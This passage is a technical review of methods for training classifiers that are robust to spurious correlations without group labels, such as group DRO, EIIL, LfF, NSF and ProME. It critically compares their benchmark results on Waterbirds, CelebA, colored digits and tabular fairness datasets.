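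$$\sum_{e}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\,\ell(\alpha s_i, y_i)\;\Big|_{\alpha=1}\right)^{2}$$

If the model were equally well suited to both environments, α = 1 would be the best scale in each and both derivatives would be zero. EIIL finds the split that violates this condition the most.

Suppose a model uses only the background, which matches the bird in 95 percent of the images. ERM would set its scores to about ±2.94, which correspond to 95 percent confidence. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scale of the scores is −0.147 for an image with a matching background and 2.80 for a mismatched one, so a larger scale would lower the loss on the first and raise it on the second. These derivatives average to about zero over the whole training set (0.95 × −0.147 + 0.05 × 2.80 ≈ 0), and roughly to zero in each part of a random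 split. EIIL's objective is highest when all the matching images are in one environment and all the mismatched ones in the other, which is the split that group DRO needs. A reference model that relied less on the background would give a weaker signal.

### Training on inexact groups

Guessed groups always contain some mistakes, and these matter most when the true group is small. Suppose a classifier recognizes the background in 95 percent of the Waterbirds images. Among the waterbirds, it would correctly label about 53 of the 56 images with a land background, but it would also label about 53 of the 1,057 images with a water background as land. About half of the images in the guessed group of waterbirds on land would then actually have a water background.

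Group DRO still gives some protection when a guessed group includes examples from other groups. If a true group makes up a share π of the guessed group, the average loss of its members there is at most 1/π times the guessed group's average loss. When half of the guessed group is wrong, those members' average loss can be up to twice the loss that group DRO controls.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with inexact group labels on CelebA. It reached 78.9 percent worst-group accuracy, closing 84 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO with the correct groups. The training groups came from human labels for five other attributes on all 162,770 training photos, so the test measures the effect of imperfect groups, not how much labeling could be avoided.

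Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, reduce the number of labels. They train a classifier to recognize the attribute from the group-labeled validation data, apply it to the training data, and run group DRO with its probabilities. If p_ig is the probability that example i belongs to group g, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ig}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ig}$$

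The second term is the adjustment for group size from ordinary group DRO, with the sum of the probabilities in place of the number of examples. If a landbird has a 60 percent chance of being on water and a loss of 2, it adds 1.2 to the total loss of landbirds on water and 0.8 to that of landbirds on land. A hard label would assign the full loss of 2 to landbirds on water. When every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as group DRO's.

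Ghosal and Li compared hard and probabilistic labels for several ways of guessing the attribute. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy with hard labels before the slash and probabilistic labels after it.

| Source of the guesses | Group labels for guessing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute classifier | Full validation set | 88.0 / 91.0 | 88.6 / 90.0 |
| Attribute classifier | 5% of validation set | 87.5 / 89.2 | 87.5 / 89.4 |
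| Semi-supervised classifier | Full validation set | 89.0 / 91.0 | 89.8 / 89.8 |
| Semi-supervised classifier | 5% of validation set | 87.1 / 89.2 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
| Zero-shot classifier | None | 87.6 / 89.4 | 87.8 / 88.8 |
| True groups (oracle) | Training and validation sets | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Using probabilities instead of hard labels gave an average gain of 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. The table has no error bars. Its semi-supervised results with hard labels are identical to those of an earlier method, Spread Spurious Attribute. Ghosal and Li probably copied them, so the two semi-supervised rows are not controlled comparisons.

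On CelebA, the main version beat the oracle by 1.3 points, using group labels for only the 19,867 validation photos, while the oracle used them for all 182,637 training and validation photos. With only 988 labels, it beat the oracle by 0.7 points. But the standard deviations over three runs were 0.9 for the main version and 1.5 for the oracle, so the 1.3-point lead has a standard error of about 1.0. The results therefore show only that the method matches the oracle on CelebA.

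Even hard guesses came within 0.1 points of the oracle there when the classifier had the full validation set, probably because sex is easy to recognize in a photo of a face. This is far above GEORGE's 53.7 percent. The two methods ran in different setups, but the main difference is that GEORGE has to discover which attribute matters, while Ghosal and Li's classifier learns a known one. The zero-shot version also needs someone to name the attribute, and the paper's general rule of selecting models by worst-group validation accuracy suggests that it still used some group labels.

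The method also scored higher than the oracle on text, with 78.9 percent against 77.5 on MultiNLI and 73.6 against 69.1 on CivilComments. The lead on CivilComments is about four times its standard error. On MultiNLI, however, guessing is unnecessary, because a search for four negation words gives the exact attribute of every sentence pair.

Nguyen and colleagues train the network with ERM on data without group labels, then retrain only the last layer with group DRO on a limited amount of separate data with group labels. They keep the two datasets separate because a network memorizes its training examples. In their plots of Waterbirds features, minority images were easier to tell apart from majority images when the network had not trained on them. The method resembles DFR and does not guess group labels. It adds only one hyperparameter, the fraction of the labeled data to set aside for the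 last layer. Nguyen and colleagues report results competitive with group DRO.

### Three methods from 2025 and 2026

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates majority and minority examples by their distance from the class centers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) builds the guessed groups into the network as a tree. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the training data in half during training and later refits the last layer with true group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the gap in points to the same paper's group DRO figure in parentheses.

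| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample clustering (NSF) | None | 91.1 (−0.3) | 84.3 (−4.6) | 73.1 (−4.6) | 79.5 (+9.6) |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0 (−2.7) | 86.1 (−3.2) | – | – |
| ProME | Validation, to fit and select | 93.1 (+1.7) | 89.3 (+0.4) | – | 78.7 (+8.7) |

#### Sample clustering

The method of Li and colleagues, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), starts from a network trained with ERM and changes only what comes after its features:

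1. Compute the center of each class, which is the average of its members' features.
2. Assign an example to the guessed minority if it lies closer to the center of another class than to its own.
3. Average the guessed minority and guessed majority of each class separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages.
4. Learn a rescaling of the features that moves every example toward the midpoint for its class.
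5. Retrain the last layer on the rescaled features, drawing equally from the guessed minority and majority.

A two-feature example shows why this can work. Let the core feature equal the class, +1 or −1, and let the spurious feature be twice as strong, +2 or −2, with the same sign as the class in 95 percent of cases. With the spurious feature written first, the center of the positive class is (1.8, 1) and the center of the negative class is (−1.8, −1). A minority example of the positive class lies at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from its own center and 4.0 from the other, so step 2 identifies it correctly. The midpoint between this example and a majority example of the same class, at (2, 1), is (0, 1), where the spurious feature is zero.

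In this model, the separation works when (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where ρ is the share of examples that fit the correlation and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one. At ρ = 0.95, B must exceed 1.05. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work when the spurious feature is weaker.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.9 percent with the rescaling alone, 86.9 with equal sampling alone and 91.4 with both. Accuracy was only 74.0 percent, close to ERM's 72.6, when the midpoints were calculated from random examples instead of the guessed groups, so the guesses mattered. The method uses no group labels and keeps the model from the last pass instead of selecting one. But it learns the rescaling on the validation data, and on Waterbirds it may still benefit from the balanced backgrounds in that data.

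#### Neural classification trees

The June 2026 method begins like JTT, with one to three passes of ordinary training. It then splits each class into an "easy" node for examples the model classified correctly and a "hard" node for those it got wrong, so a two-class problem has four nodes. The network trains to predict the node, with weighting or sampling to balance the nodes, and the highest-scoring node determines the class. Repeating the procedure gives eight nodes. Unlike JTT's final model, this one also guesses each test example's group.

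The researchers choose hyperparameters and tree depth without group labels. They group validation examples by the node the model predicts and use the lowest accuracy among these guessed groups as the score. Over the course of training, this score had a rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy of 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. The second result is more informative because CelebA's validation set isn't balanced.

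The guesses were far from perfect. On CelebA, 73 percent of blond men ended up in the hard blond node, but only 74 percent of blond women in the easy one. Blond women far outnumber blond men, so with the training set's group sizes, men could make up as little as 15 percent of the hard node.

The paper's theory assumes that the first model predicts the spurious attribute 98 percent of the time. On Waterbirds, 72 percent of that model's errors would then be on minority images, but in JTT's error set the figure was only about 46 percent. The theory also leaves out class imbalance, which the researchers say could make the guesses worse.

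The method also depends on the minority being hard to learn. On a digit dataset where the rare group was the digit 8, ERM already reached 93.9 percent and the tree 93.7, while the oracle reached 96.8. The first model's errors did little to identify the groups there, and the rank correlation of the selection score fell to 0.43.

#### ProME

ProME first trains for five passes with a classifier that compares each example's features to an average for each class. An example's margin is its similarity to the average of its own class minus its similarity to that of the other class. ProME splits the training data at the median margin into two environments, then continues training with a penalty for differences between them in average loss or in the best scale for the model's scores. Finally, it freezes several saved checkpoints, fits a new last layer to each with group-balanced validation data, as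 DFR does, and keeps the combination with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. That choice is somewhat optimistic because it uses the same examples to fit and rank the last layers.

Wang and colleagues report that minority images made up 68 percent of the low-margin environment on Waterbirds, but this figure comes from test images, half of which are minority images. Only 5 percent of the training images are minority images, so the median split can at most double their share, to 10 percent of the low-margin half.

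It also makes the paper's guarantee almost useless for this dataset. The bound on worst-group accuracy subtracts a distance between each true group and the most similar guessed environment, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3 percent of an environment of about 2,400 images, so the distance is at least 0.977 and the guaranteed accuracy is at most 2.3 percent.

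A controlled test on Waterbirds gives better evidence of what the guessed groups contribute. Wang and colleagues changed one part of the first stage at a time and left the second stage unchanged.

| First stage | Before refitting the last layer | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margin split (standard) | 78.9 ± 3.6 | 90.3 ± 1.8 |
| Split by loss instead of margin | 81.2 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 1.2 |
| Margin split from a separate, fixed model | 69.0 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |
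| No penalty | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 1.7 |

Without the penalty, the split has no effect on training, because the average over two halves of equal size is the ordinary average loss. The last row is therefore essentially ERM followed by a refit, and it did as well as the full method. The groups helped before the refit but not after it. In another comparison in the paper, the margin split beat the loss split by 3.6 points on Waterbirds, but its class averages used true group labels from the training data.

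ProME's refit depends on held-out data. When it used group-balanced training data instead of validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5 to 73.8 percent. On CelebA, choosing among several refitted checkpoints gave 89.3 percent, compared with 86.9 for a single checkpoint. ProME's high scores seem to come mostly from validation group labels, which makes it more comparable to DFR than to a label-free method.

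### Copied baselines

Ghosal and Li appear to have run group DRO themselves. The three newer papers took its results on the standard datasets from earlier work, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their main table gives "reported rather than controlled comparisons". The starting points also differ:

| Paper | ERM, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
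| Ghosal and Li | 63.2 | 47.2 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 72.6 | 47.2 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* | 63.3 | 40.3 | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 74.9 | 46.9 | 91.4 | 88.9 |

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* credits its group DRO figures to Sagawa and colleagues, but their best results were 91.4 and 88.9. That mismatch changes little, but the error for EIIL may be much larger. The same paper lists EIIL at 87.3 percent on Waterbirds, while Ghosal and Li list 78.7, as do Wang and colleagues. Measured against the ERM and group DRO scores in *Just Train Twice*, EIIL closed 78 percent of the gap if the 87.3 figure is right, or 32 percent if 78.7 is.

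All four papers correctly give JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1 percent; its average accuracy is near 88 percent. Li and colleagues mistakenly mark JTT and AFR as using no group labels in validation, although both methods' scores come from models tuned with them. This makes the comparison unfair to NSF. When tuned without those labels, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of only 40.6 percent on CelebA.

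CivilComments shows most clearly that group DRO results copied from other papers may not be comparable. NSF and ProME exceed their group DRO figures there by about 9 points. No method had a lead that large in studies that trained group DRO alongside it. The comparison by LaBonte and colleagues lists group DRO at 80.4 percent on CivilComments, higher than either method, possibly because it defines the groups differently. ProME's first stage can't easily explain the lead, since its variants ended within 0.34 points of each other on this dataset after the refit. The lead is weak evidence about guessing groups until someone runs group DRO in the same code.

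The low ERM scores also raise the share of the gap that a method appears to close, but the size of this effect depends on which labels the method uses. With the retuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues as the baseline, the classification tree's share on CelebA falls from 93 to 67 percent, and NSF's from 89 to 50 percent. However, that ERM used group labels for model selection, and these two methods did not. A fairer baseline is the 57.6 percent that ERM reached in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues when models were selected by worst-class accuracy. Against that baseline, the tree closed 90 percent of the gap and NSF 85 percent.

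Retraining the last layer on balanced classes, which also needs no group labels, is a harder baseline to beat. It reached 73.7 percent on CelebA, about 11 points below NSF and 12 below the tree. NSF also scored about 8 points higher on MultiNLI, where balancing the classes can't help. On Waterbirds, class-balanced retraining reached 89.0 percent in one study and 92.6 in another, about the same as NSF and the tree. On the CheXpert X-rays it reached 75.8 percent, compared with 70.2 for NSF. Guessing the groups seems to improve on class balancing for CelebA and MultiNLI, but the results for NSF and the tree come only from the researchers who developed them.

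## How correlation strength and group size change the result

A spurious correlation can do more damage when the attribute predicts the class better or when fewer training examples break the pattern. In a dataset of fixed size, both usually change together. For example, raising the share of matching examples from 95 to 99 percent in a set of 10,000 images cuts the mismatched ones from 500 to 100. Label-free methods gained the most over ERM when the correlation was strong and affected nearly every example. When it was weak or affected only a few examples, LfF often did worse than ERM.

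### Colored digits with different shares of exceptions

In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained ERM and LfF on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each digit usually appears in its own color. They varied the share of training images that break this pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent on test images that break it, averaged over five runs. The last column is the share of ERM's errors on these images that LfF removed.

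| Training images that break the match | ERM | LfF | LfF's lead in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27.0 | 59.1 | 32.0 | 44% |
| 1% | 44.1 | 74.9 | 30.8 | 55% |
| 2% | 63.1 | 81.6 | 18.5 | 50% |
| 5% | 79.5 | 85.4 | 6.0 | 29% |
| 20% | 92.0 | 90.0 | −2.1 | −26% |

LfF's lead over ERM shrinks from 32 points to 6 partly because ERM makes fewer errors when more images break the match. But LfF also removes a smaller share of those errors with 5 percent mismatched images, and with 20 percent it makes more errors than ERM. Two related label-free methods, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble, also fall below ERM at 20 percent. The correlation is still harmful at 20 percent, since ERM is 7.3 points less accurate on mismatched images than on matching ones.

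These accuracies are averages over many groups. Ten digits and ten colors make 90 mismatched combinations, and accuracy on the worst one could be much lower.

The results on photos were less regular. On BFFHQ, a set of face photos with age as the class and gender as the attribute, LfF led ERM by 3.7 points at the 0.5 percent ratio but trailed by 11.6 at 20 percent. On versions of Waterbirds, LfF was more accurate than ERM on mismatched images at every ratio, by as much as 28.2 points at 2 percent, but less accurate over the whole test set. Half of the test images have matching backgrounds, so the published averages imply that at 2 percent LfF classified only 56 percent of those correctly, compared with 90 percent for ERM. LfF had overcorrected and now did worse on matching images than on mismatched ones.

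Lee and colleagues found that using attribute labels to choose models helped most when the correlation was strong. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its validation accuracy on matching and mismatched examples, which is low if either accuracy is low. Choosing by this score instead of average accuracy raised accuracy on mismatched digits by 10.9 points at the 0.5 percent ratio but by less than 0.1 points at 20 percent, averaged over the nine methods they tested. On Waterbirds, the gain fell from 18.8 to 4.8 points as the correlation weakened.

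The experiments did not include group DRO, but Nam and colleagues had compared it with LfF in 2020 on the colored digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in which each kind of object usually has its own kind of distortion. Each cell gives accuracy on mismatched test images for ERM, LfF and group DRO, in that order.

| Training images that break the match | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
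|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 28.2 / 63.5 / 57.1 | 10.5 / 28.6 / 24.4 |
| 1% | 44.8 / 74.2 / 69.6 | 14.2 / 39.6 / 28.0 |
| 2% | 58.1 / 80.7 / 74.3 | 22.7 / 48.7 / 35.1 |
| 5% | 75.2 / 85.8 / 83.1 | 39.4 / 59.6 / 49.0 |

LfF beat group DRO in every cell. By the gap formula, it closed 119 to 140 percent of the gap on the digits and 130 to 211 percent on the photos. Shares this high suggest that group DRO was a weak oracle here. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so at a ratio of 0.5 percent, at most 300 are mismatched, or about three for each of the 90 combinations. A network can easily memorize three images, so group DRO would especially need strong regularization and an adjustment for group size in this setting.

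Other methods that use attribute labels did no better. REPAIR, which reweights the training examples, reached 57.3 percent on the digits at the 0.5 percent ratio, about the same as group DRO. Lee and colleagues tested EnD, which reached 29.4 percent, barely above ERM.

The two studies' LfF accuracies on the digits are within 4.5 points of each other at all four ratios, so a second team reproduced the method's gains on this dataset. At 5 percent, LfF's lead over ERM was smaller in the later study, at 6.0 points compared with 10.6 in the original, mainly because ERM scored higher in the later study.

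### Separating strength from size

Changing the ratio on Colored MNIST changes both the strength of the correlation and the number of exceptions. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that assumes unlimited data, so only the groups' proportions matter and strength can be considered alone.

Each example in the model has a core feature, which depends on the class y (+1 or −1), and a second feature, which depends on the attribute. Both have normally distributed scatter. The numbers m₁ and m₂ measure how well each feature separates its two values. A linear classifier gives the second feature a weight τ relative to the core feature and shifts its cutoff by b. Its accuracy on a group is

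$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\, m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is +1 if the attribute matches the class and −1 if it doesn't. (The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced sign, which would make a good classifier wrong on most of the negative class. The corrected version reproduces the paper's 92.1 percent for balanced data.)

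Suppose that m₁ = m₂ = 2, the classes are equally common, and the classifier is the one with the highest accuracy on the training distribution. Solving for τ gives these accuracies:

| Examples that match | Accuracy on mismatched groups | Accuracy on matching groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 80% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 70.9% | 97.3% |
| 99.5% | 52.9% | 97.7% |

A strong correlation lowers accuracy on the minority groups even when there are plenty of examples and the model memorizes none of them. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help.

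Small groups alone do no harm in this model. Suppose one attribute value is seven times as common as the other in both classes. Each of the two small groups then makes up 6.25 percent of the data, but the attribute gives no information about the class. The best classifier therefore has τ = 0, and its accuracy is 92.1 percent on every group.

Real networks have limited data, so group size can still matter through memorization. The closest test on a standard dataset is the rerun by Idrissi and colleagues, where group subsampling beat ERM on Waterbirds by 3.6 points with only 56 images per group. That was evidently enough to do well once the background no longer predicted the class, at least with a pretrained network.

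Pan and colleagues tested whether other proportions can work as well as equal group sizes. They trained networks on 343 mixtures of the four groups for each of four datasets, based on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and UrbanCars (photos of cars against urban or rural backgrounds). Many unbalanced mixtures matched the balanced one's average accuracy over the groups, and some exceeded it. But the attribute matched the class in at most 87.5 percent of the examples of either class, so the result doesn't apply to correlations as strong as those in the original Waterbirds or Colored MNIST. With so many mixtures, a few would also beat the balanced one by chance.

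The model can also be used to choose which groups to enlarge or shrink for the fastest improvement. On one mixture of synthetic Waterbirds images, repeating examples until the groups were equal in size changed worst-group accuracy only from 37.6 to 36.6 percent, while repeating them to reach the mixture chosen with the model raised it to 54.1 percent. Removing examples worked much better, giving 83.7 percent for equal groups and 84.8 percent for the chosen mixture. For these two removal results, the paper also reports average group accuracies of 77.7 and 90.1 percent, but the 77.7 must be wrong because an average over groups can't be lower than the accuracy of the worst group, which was 83.7 percent.

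Pan and colleagues also refit the last layer in DFR and SELF on an unbalanced mixture instead of balanced data, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about the same. Choosing the mixture requires group labels, but the result suggests that a label-free method need not balance the groups exactly. JTT's results on Waterbirds are consistent with this, since its upweighting left the groups far from balanced but made the background a poor predictor of the class.

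### When the correlation is weak or rare

In most benchmarks, every value of the attribute predicts a class, as both backgrounds do in Waterbirds. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real data often look different, with correlations that are weaker or involve only a few attribute values. They measure the strength of the correlation for one attribute value a by how far it shifts the distribution of classes:

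$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

Strength is zero when an attribute value gives no information about the class. Prevalence is the share of examples whose attribute value has a strength above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 100 percent in the benchmarks examined, but only 8 percent in COCO, a collection of web photos where skateboards appear mostly with men, and 15 percent in the COMPAS records of criminal risk scores.

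Kuang and colleagues then built versions of Colored MNIST that vary strength and prevalence. In the table, a color is predictive if it appears with one digit more often than with the others. The accuracies are for test images that pair a predictive color with one of the other digits. The last row gives overall accuracy instead, because no color is predictive there. The last column is for a modified version of LfF.

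| Correlation | Predictive colors | Images of that color with the matching digit | ERM | LfF | Modified LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 10 | 98% | 48.5 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Strong but rare | 1 | 98% | 85.2 | 58.0 | 90.5 |
| Weak | 10 | 50% | 91.1 | 68.4 | 91.0 |
| None | 0 | 10% | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

LfF led ERM by 17.1 points when the correlation was strong and common but trailed by more than 20 points in the other three cases. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF led by 5.9 points in the first case and trailed by 8.2, 7.5 and 15.9 points in the others.

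The paper describes the weak correlation as low in prevalence too, but by its formula each color has a strength of about 0.37, well above the threshold of 0.1, so all ten colors would count as predictive. That row is better read as a change in strength alone, from about 3.2 to 0.37.

The number of exceptions to a correlation alone is a poor guide to how well a model will classify them, because the correlation's prevalence also matters. In the strong but rare setting, only one of the ten colors predicts the digit. If the colors are equally common, 0.2 percent of the training images have that color and the wrong digit, a tenth as many as when all ten colors are predictive. Yet ERM's accuracy on these exceptions was 85.2 percent, compared with 48.5 percent with ten predictive colors. ERM could learn the shapes of the digits from the 90 percent of images in other colors, which gave no clue to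 the digit.

Those neutral images also cause LfF's poor results. LfF gives an image a low weight when its biased model already classifies it well. With ten strongly predictive colors, most of these images fit the correlation. With only one such color, the biased model has to learn the digits themselves to classify the neutral images, so they get low weights too. Kuang and colleagues found this pattern when they tracked the weights during training. The debiased model then learns too little from most of the data. LfF's accuracy on neutral images was 63.7 percent, compared with 90.3 percent for ERM.

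Their remedy is to cut the images into patches and shuffle them before training the biased model. This destroys the digit's shape but keeps its color, so the biased model can learn little except the correlation. The debiased model still trains on the original images. As the table shows, the modified LfF was about level with ERM on the weak correlation and 5.3 points ahead on the strong but rare one. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it still trailed ERM by 10.6 points when there was no correlation, probably because shuffling doesn't remove the colors and textures that help identify objects. The remedy doesn't require group labels, but someone has to know which features matter for the task.

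LfF might have done less harm with better tuning, because Kuang and colleagues ran the existing methods with the default hyperparameters from the original papers. Lee and colleagues tuned each method on validation data with attribute labels, and in their experiments LfF trailed ERM by only 2.1 points at the 20 percent ratio. The correlation there was also stronger than in the weak design, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from tuning. The results with default settings are still relevant, because an engineer who doesn't know whether a dataset has a spurious correlation would struggle to tune for it.

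### Why CVaR DRO can miss a small group

CVaR DRO protects any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, but this protection can be useless when the group is small and the model makes many errors on the rest of the data.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 training examples belong to a minority group, and the model makes 50 errors on the other 990. Each error has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0. With α = 1 percent, CVaR DRO averages the ten highest losses. The majority errors alone are enough to fill those ten places, so the average is 1 however many minority examples the model gets wrong.

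| | ERM | CVaR DRO, α = 1% | CVaR DRO, α = 10% | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority all correct | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Minority all wrong | 0.06 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Increasing α to 10 percent makes the objective depend on the minority's errors, but ten more errors anywhere else would have the same effect on it. Group DRO distinguishes the two cases by using labels that identify the group's ten examples.

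CVaR DRO still gives a correct upper bound on the minority's error rate, but the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. If α equals the minority's share of the data, the bound falls below 1 only when the model makes fewer training errors in total than the minority has examples. On Waterbirds, that means fewer than 56 errors, or a training accuracy above 98.8 percent. JTT's identification model misclassified about 257 images on that dataset. On CelebA, training accuracy would have to exceed 99.1 percent.

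More data in the same proportions wouldn't change this. With 100,000 examples, including 1,000 from the minority group and 5,000 majority errors, the worst 1 percent would still consist entirely of errors in both cases. Changing this would require a larger minority share or fewer majority errors.

The smooth losses used in actual training can still differ between misclassified examples, so CVaR DRO will emphasize the minority examples if their losses are higher than those of misclassified majority examples and any mislabeled examples.

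### Why four datasets can't settle the relation

The standard datasets differ greatly in how strongly the attribute and the class are correlated. Yang and colleagues measure this by normalized mutual information,

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

where H is the entropy (a measure of how unpredictable a variable is) and I(A;Y) is how much knowing the attribute A reduces the entropy of the class Y. It ranges from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The training counts given earlier produce the values below. The other columns give the share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT closed in four studies.

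| Dataset | NMI | Smallest group | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 56 | 75% | 6% | 31% | 65% |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 1,387 | 81% | −57% | 28% | 60% |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 1,521 | 48% | −1% | 25% | −150% |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 12,731 | 95% | 76% | 9% | 29% |

In the results of Yang and colleagues, JTT seems to work better when the correlation is stronger, since ranking the four datasets by the share of the gap it closes gives the same order as ranking them by NMI. But four datasets can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The order is also uncertain, because the shares on Waterbirds and CelebA are only 3 percentage points apart and have standard errors of about 20 points.

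The rank correlation is 0.8 in the study by Kuang and colleagues and −0.4 in each of the two earlier studies, so its sign depends on the study. Some of these shares come from unusual baselines. Kuang and colleagues report 76.4 percent for ERM on MultiNLI, which is about 9 points higher than in the other studies and only 2.3 points below group DRO. Their ERM on Waterbirds reached just 31 percent.

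Even with precise shares, the effect of correlation strength would be hard to isolate. Waterbirds has the strongest correlation and the smallest minimum group size, while CivilComments has the weakest correlation and the largest minimum group size. The datasets also differ in class balance, which earlier results suggest is a major reason for JTT's success on CivilComments. With four datasets and at least three properties that vary together, many explanations would fit equally well.

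The NMI also doesn't measure how easily a model can infer the attribute from the input, as Yang and colleagues point out. This matters for training because Nam and colleagues found that a correlation did harm only when the attribute was easier to learn than the class.

An attribute value can be a strong clue even when the NMI is low. In MultiNLI, 76 percent of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 33 percent of all pairs. But only 7 percent of the pairs contain such a word, so the NMI for the whole dataset is 0.04. By the measure of Kuang and colleagues, negation has a strength of 0.41 and its absence 0.003. MultiNLI therefore resembles their experiments with a strong but rare correlation, in which LfF did worse than ERM. That may be one reason why label-free methods gain little on MultiNLI, although the equal class sizes are another.

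The chest X-ray dataset CXRMultisite shows that methods can fail severely even when the NMI is moderate. Its group counts imply an NMI of about 0.13, close to CelebA's, because pneumonia is so rare that knowing the hospital adds little information about the label for most images. JTT closed none of the gap, and even group DRO reached only 19.3 percent. The smallest group has 574 training images, ten times as many as the smallest group in Waterbirds, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the failure either.

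A proper test would vary correlation strength, group size and class balance independently in one dataset, and run ERM, label-free methods and a well-regularized group DRO on every version. The experiments on colored digits come closest, but Lee and colleagues did not run group DRO, and Kuang and colleagues did not run it on their weak and rare correlations. These experiments show when LfF does better or worse than ERM, but not how much of the gap between ERM and a well-regularized group DRO it would close.

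## Tabular fairness data: Adult, LSAC and COMPAS

Fairness research tests similar methods on tables of personal records, commonly Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex. Only one of the studies below compares a label-free method with group DRO trained on the true group labels. It covers only Adult, where DRO without group labels closed none of a 14-point gap. Another label-free method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), slightly outperformed ERM on two of the three datasets in the paper that introduced it, but two later studies found no clear gain.

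### The datasets and their scores

The first two studies here to cover all three datasets are *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ARL, and *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023). They used different-sized versions of the datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Size in 2020 | Size in 2023 |
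|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census | Income above $50,000 | 40,701 | 48,842 |
| LSAC | Law school admissions | Passing the bar exam | 27,479 | 20,798 |
| COMPAS | Criminal histories | Rearrest within two years | 7,215 | 6,000 |

Lahoti and colleagues grouped people by race (Black or White), by sex, and by the four combinations of race and sex. Kenfack and colleagues compared men and women on Adult and LSAC, and two racial groups on COMPAS.

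These groups don't depend on the class, unlike those in Waterbirds or CelebA, so worst-group accuracy on the tabular data can be high even when a model fails on a rare class. For example, if 5 percent of the people in a group have high incomes, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 95 percent accurate on that group. Splitting the group by class as well would reveal an accuracy of zero on the high earners.

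Lahoti and colleagues scored their models by AUC (AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones and does not depend on the classification cutoff. On MIMICNotes, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points but left AUC almost unchanged, so AUC alone would not show this kind of gain.

The attribute can also be hard to infer from the other columns, which matters for any method that has to infer the groups from the data. Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the remaining features and the class. Kenfack and colleagues trained a neural network to predict one attribute per dataset from the features alone.

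| Attribute and study | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Lahoti and colleagues | 90% | 94% | 61% |
| Sex, Lahoti and colleagues | 84% | 58% | 78% |
| One attribute, Kenfack and colleagues | 85% (sex) | 55% (sex) | 72% (race) |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that the groups are easier to identify in Adult and LSAC than in COMPAS. But accuracy is a weak measure of how identifiable groups are when one group is much larger. If 90 percent of the people in a dataset were White, a model that always predicted "White" would be 90 percent accurate without having learned anything about race.

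Kenfack and colleagues argue that a model can hardly discriminate by an attribute that the features don't reveal. On LSAC, where sex was hardest to infer, an ordinary classifier's predicted pass rates for men and women differed by only 1.4 points. The corresponding difference on Adult was 18 points. COMPAS fits the pattern less well, because it had the largest difference, 28 points, even though race was harder to infer there than sex was on Adult.

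### Group DRO on Adult

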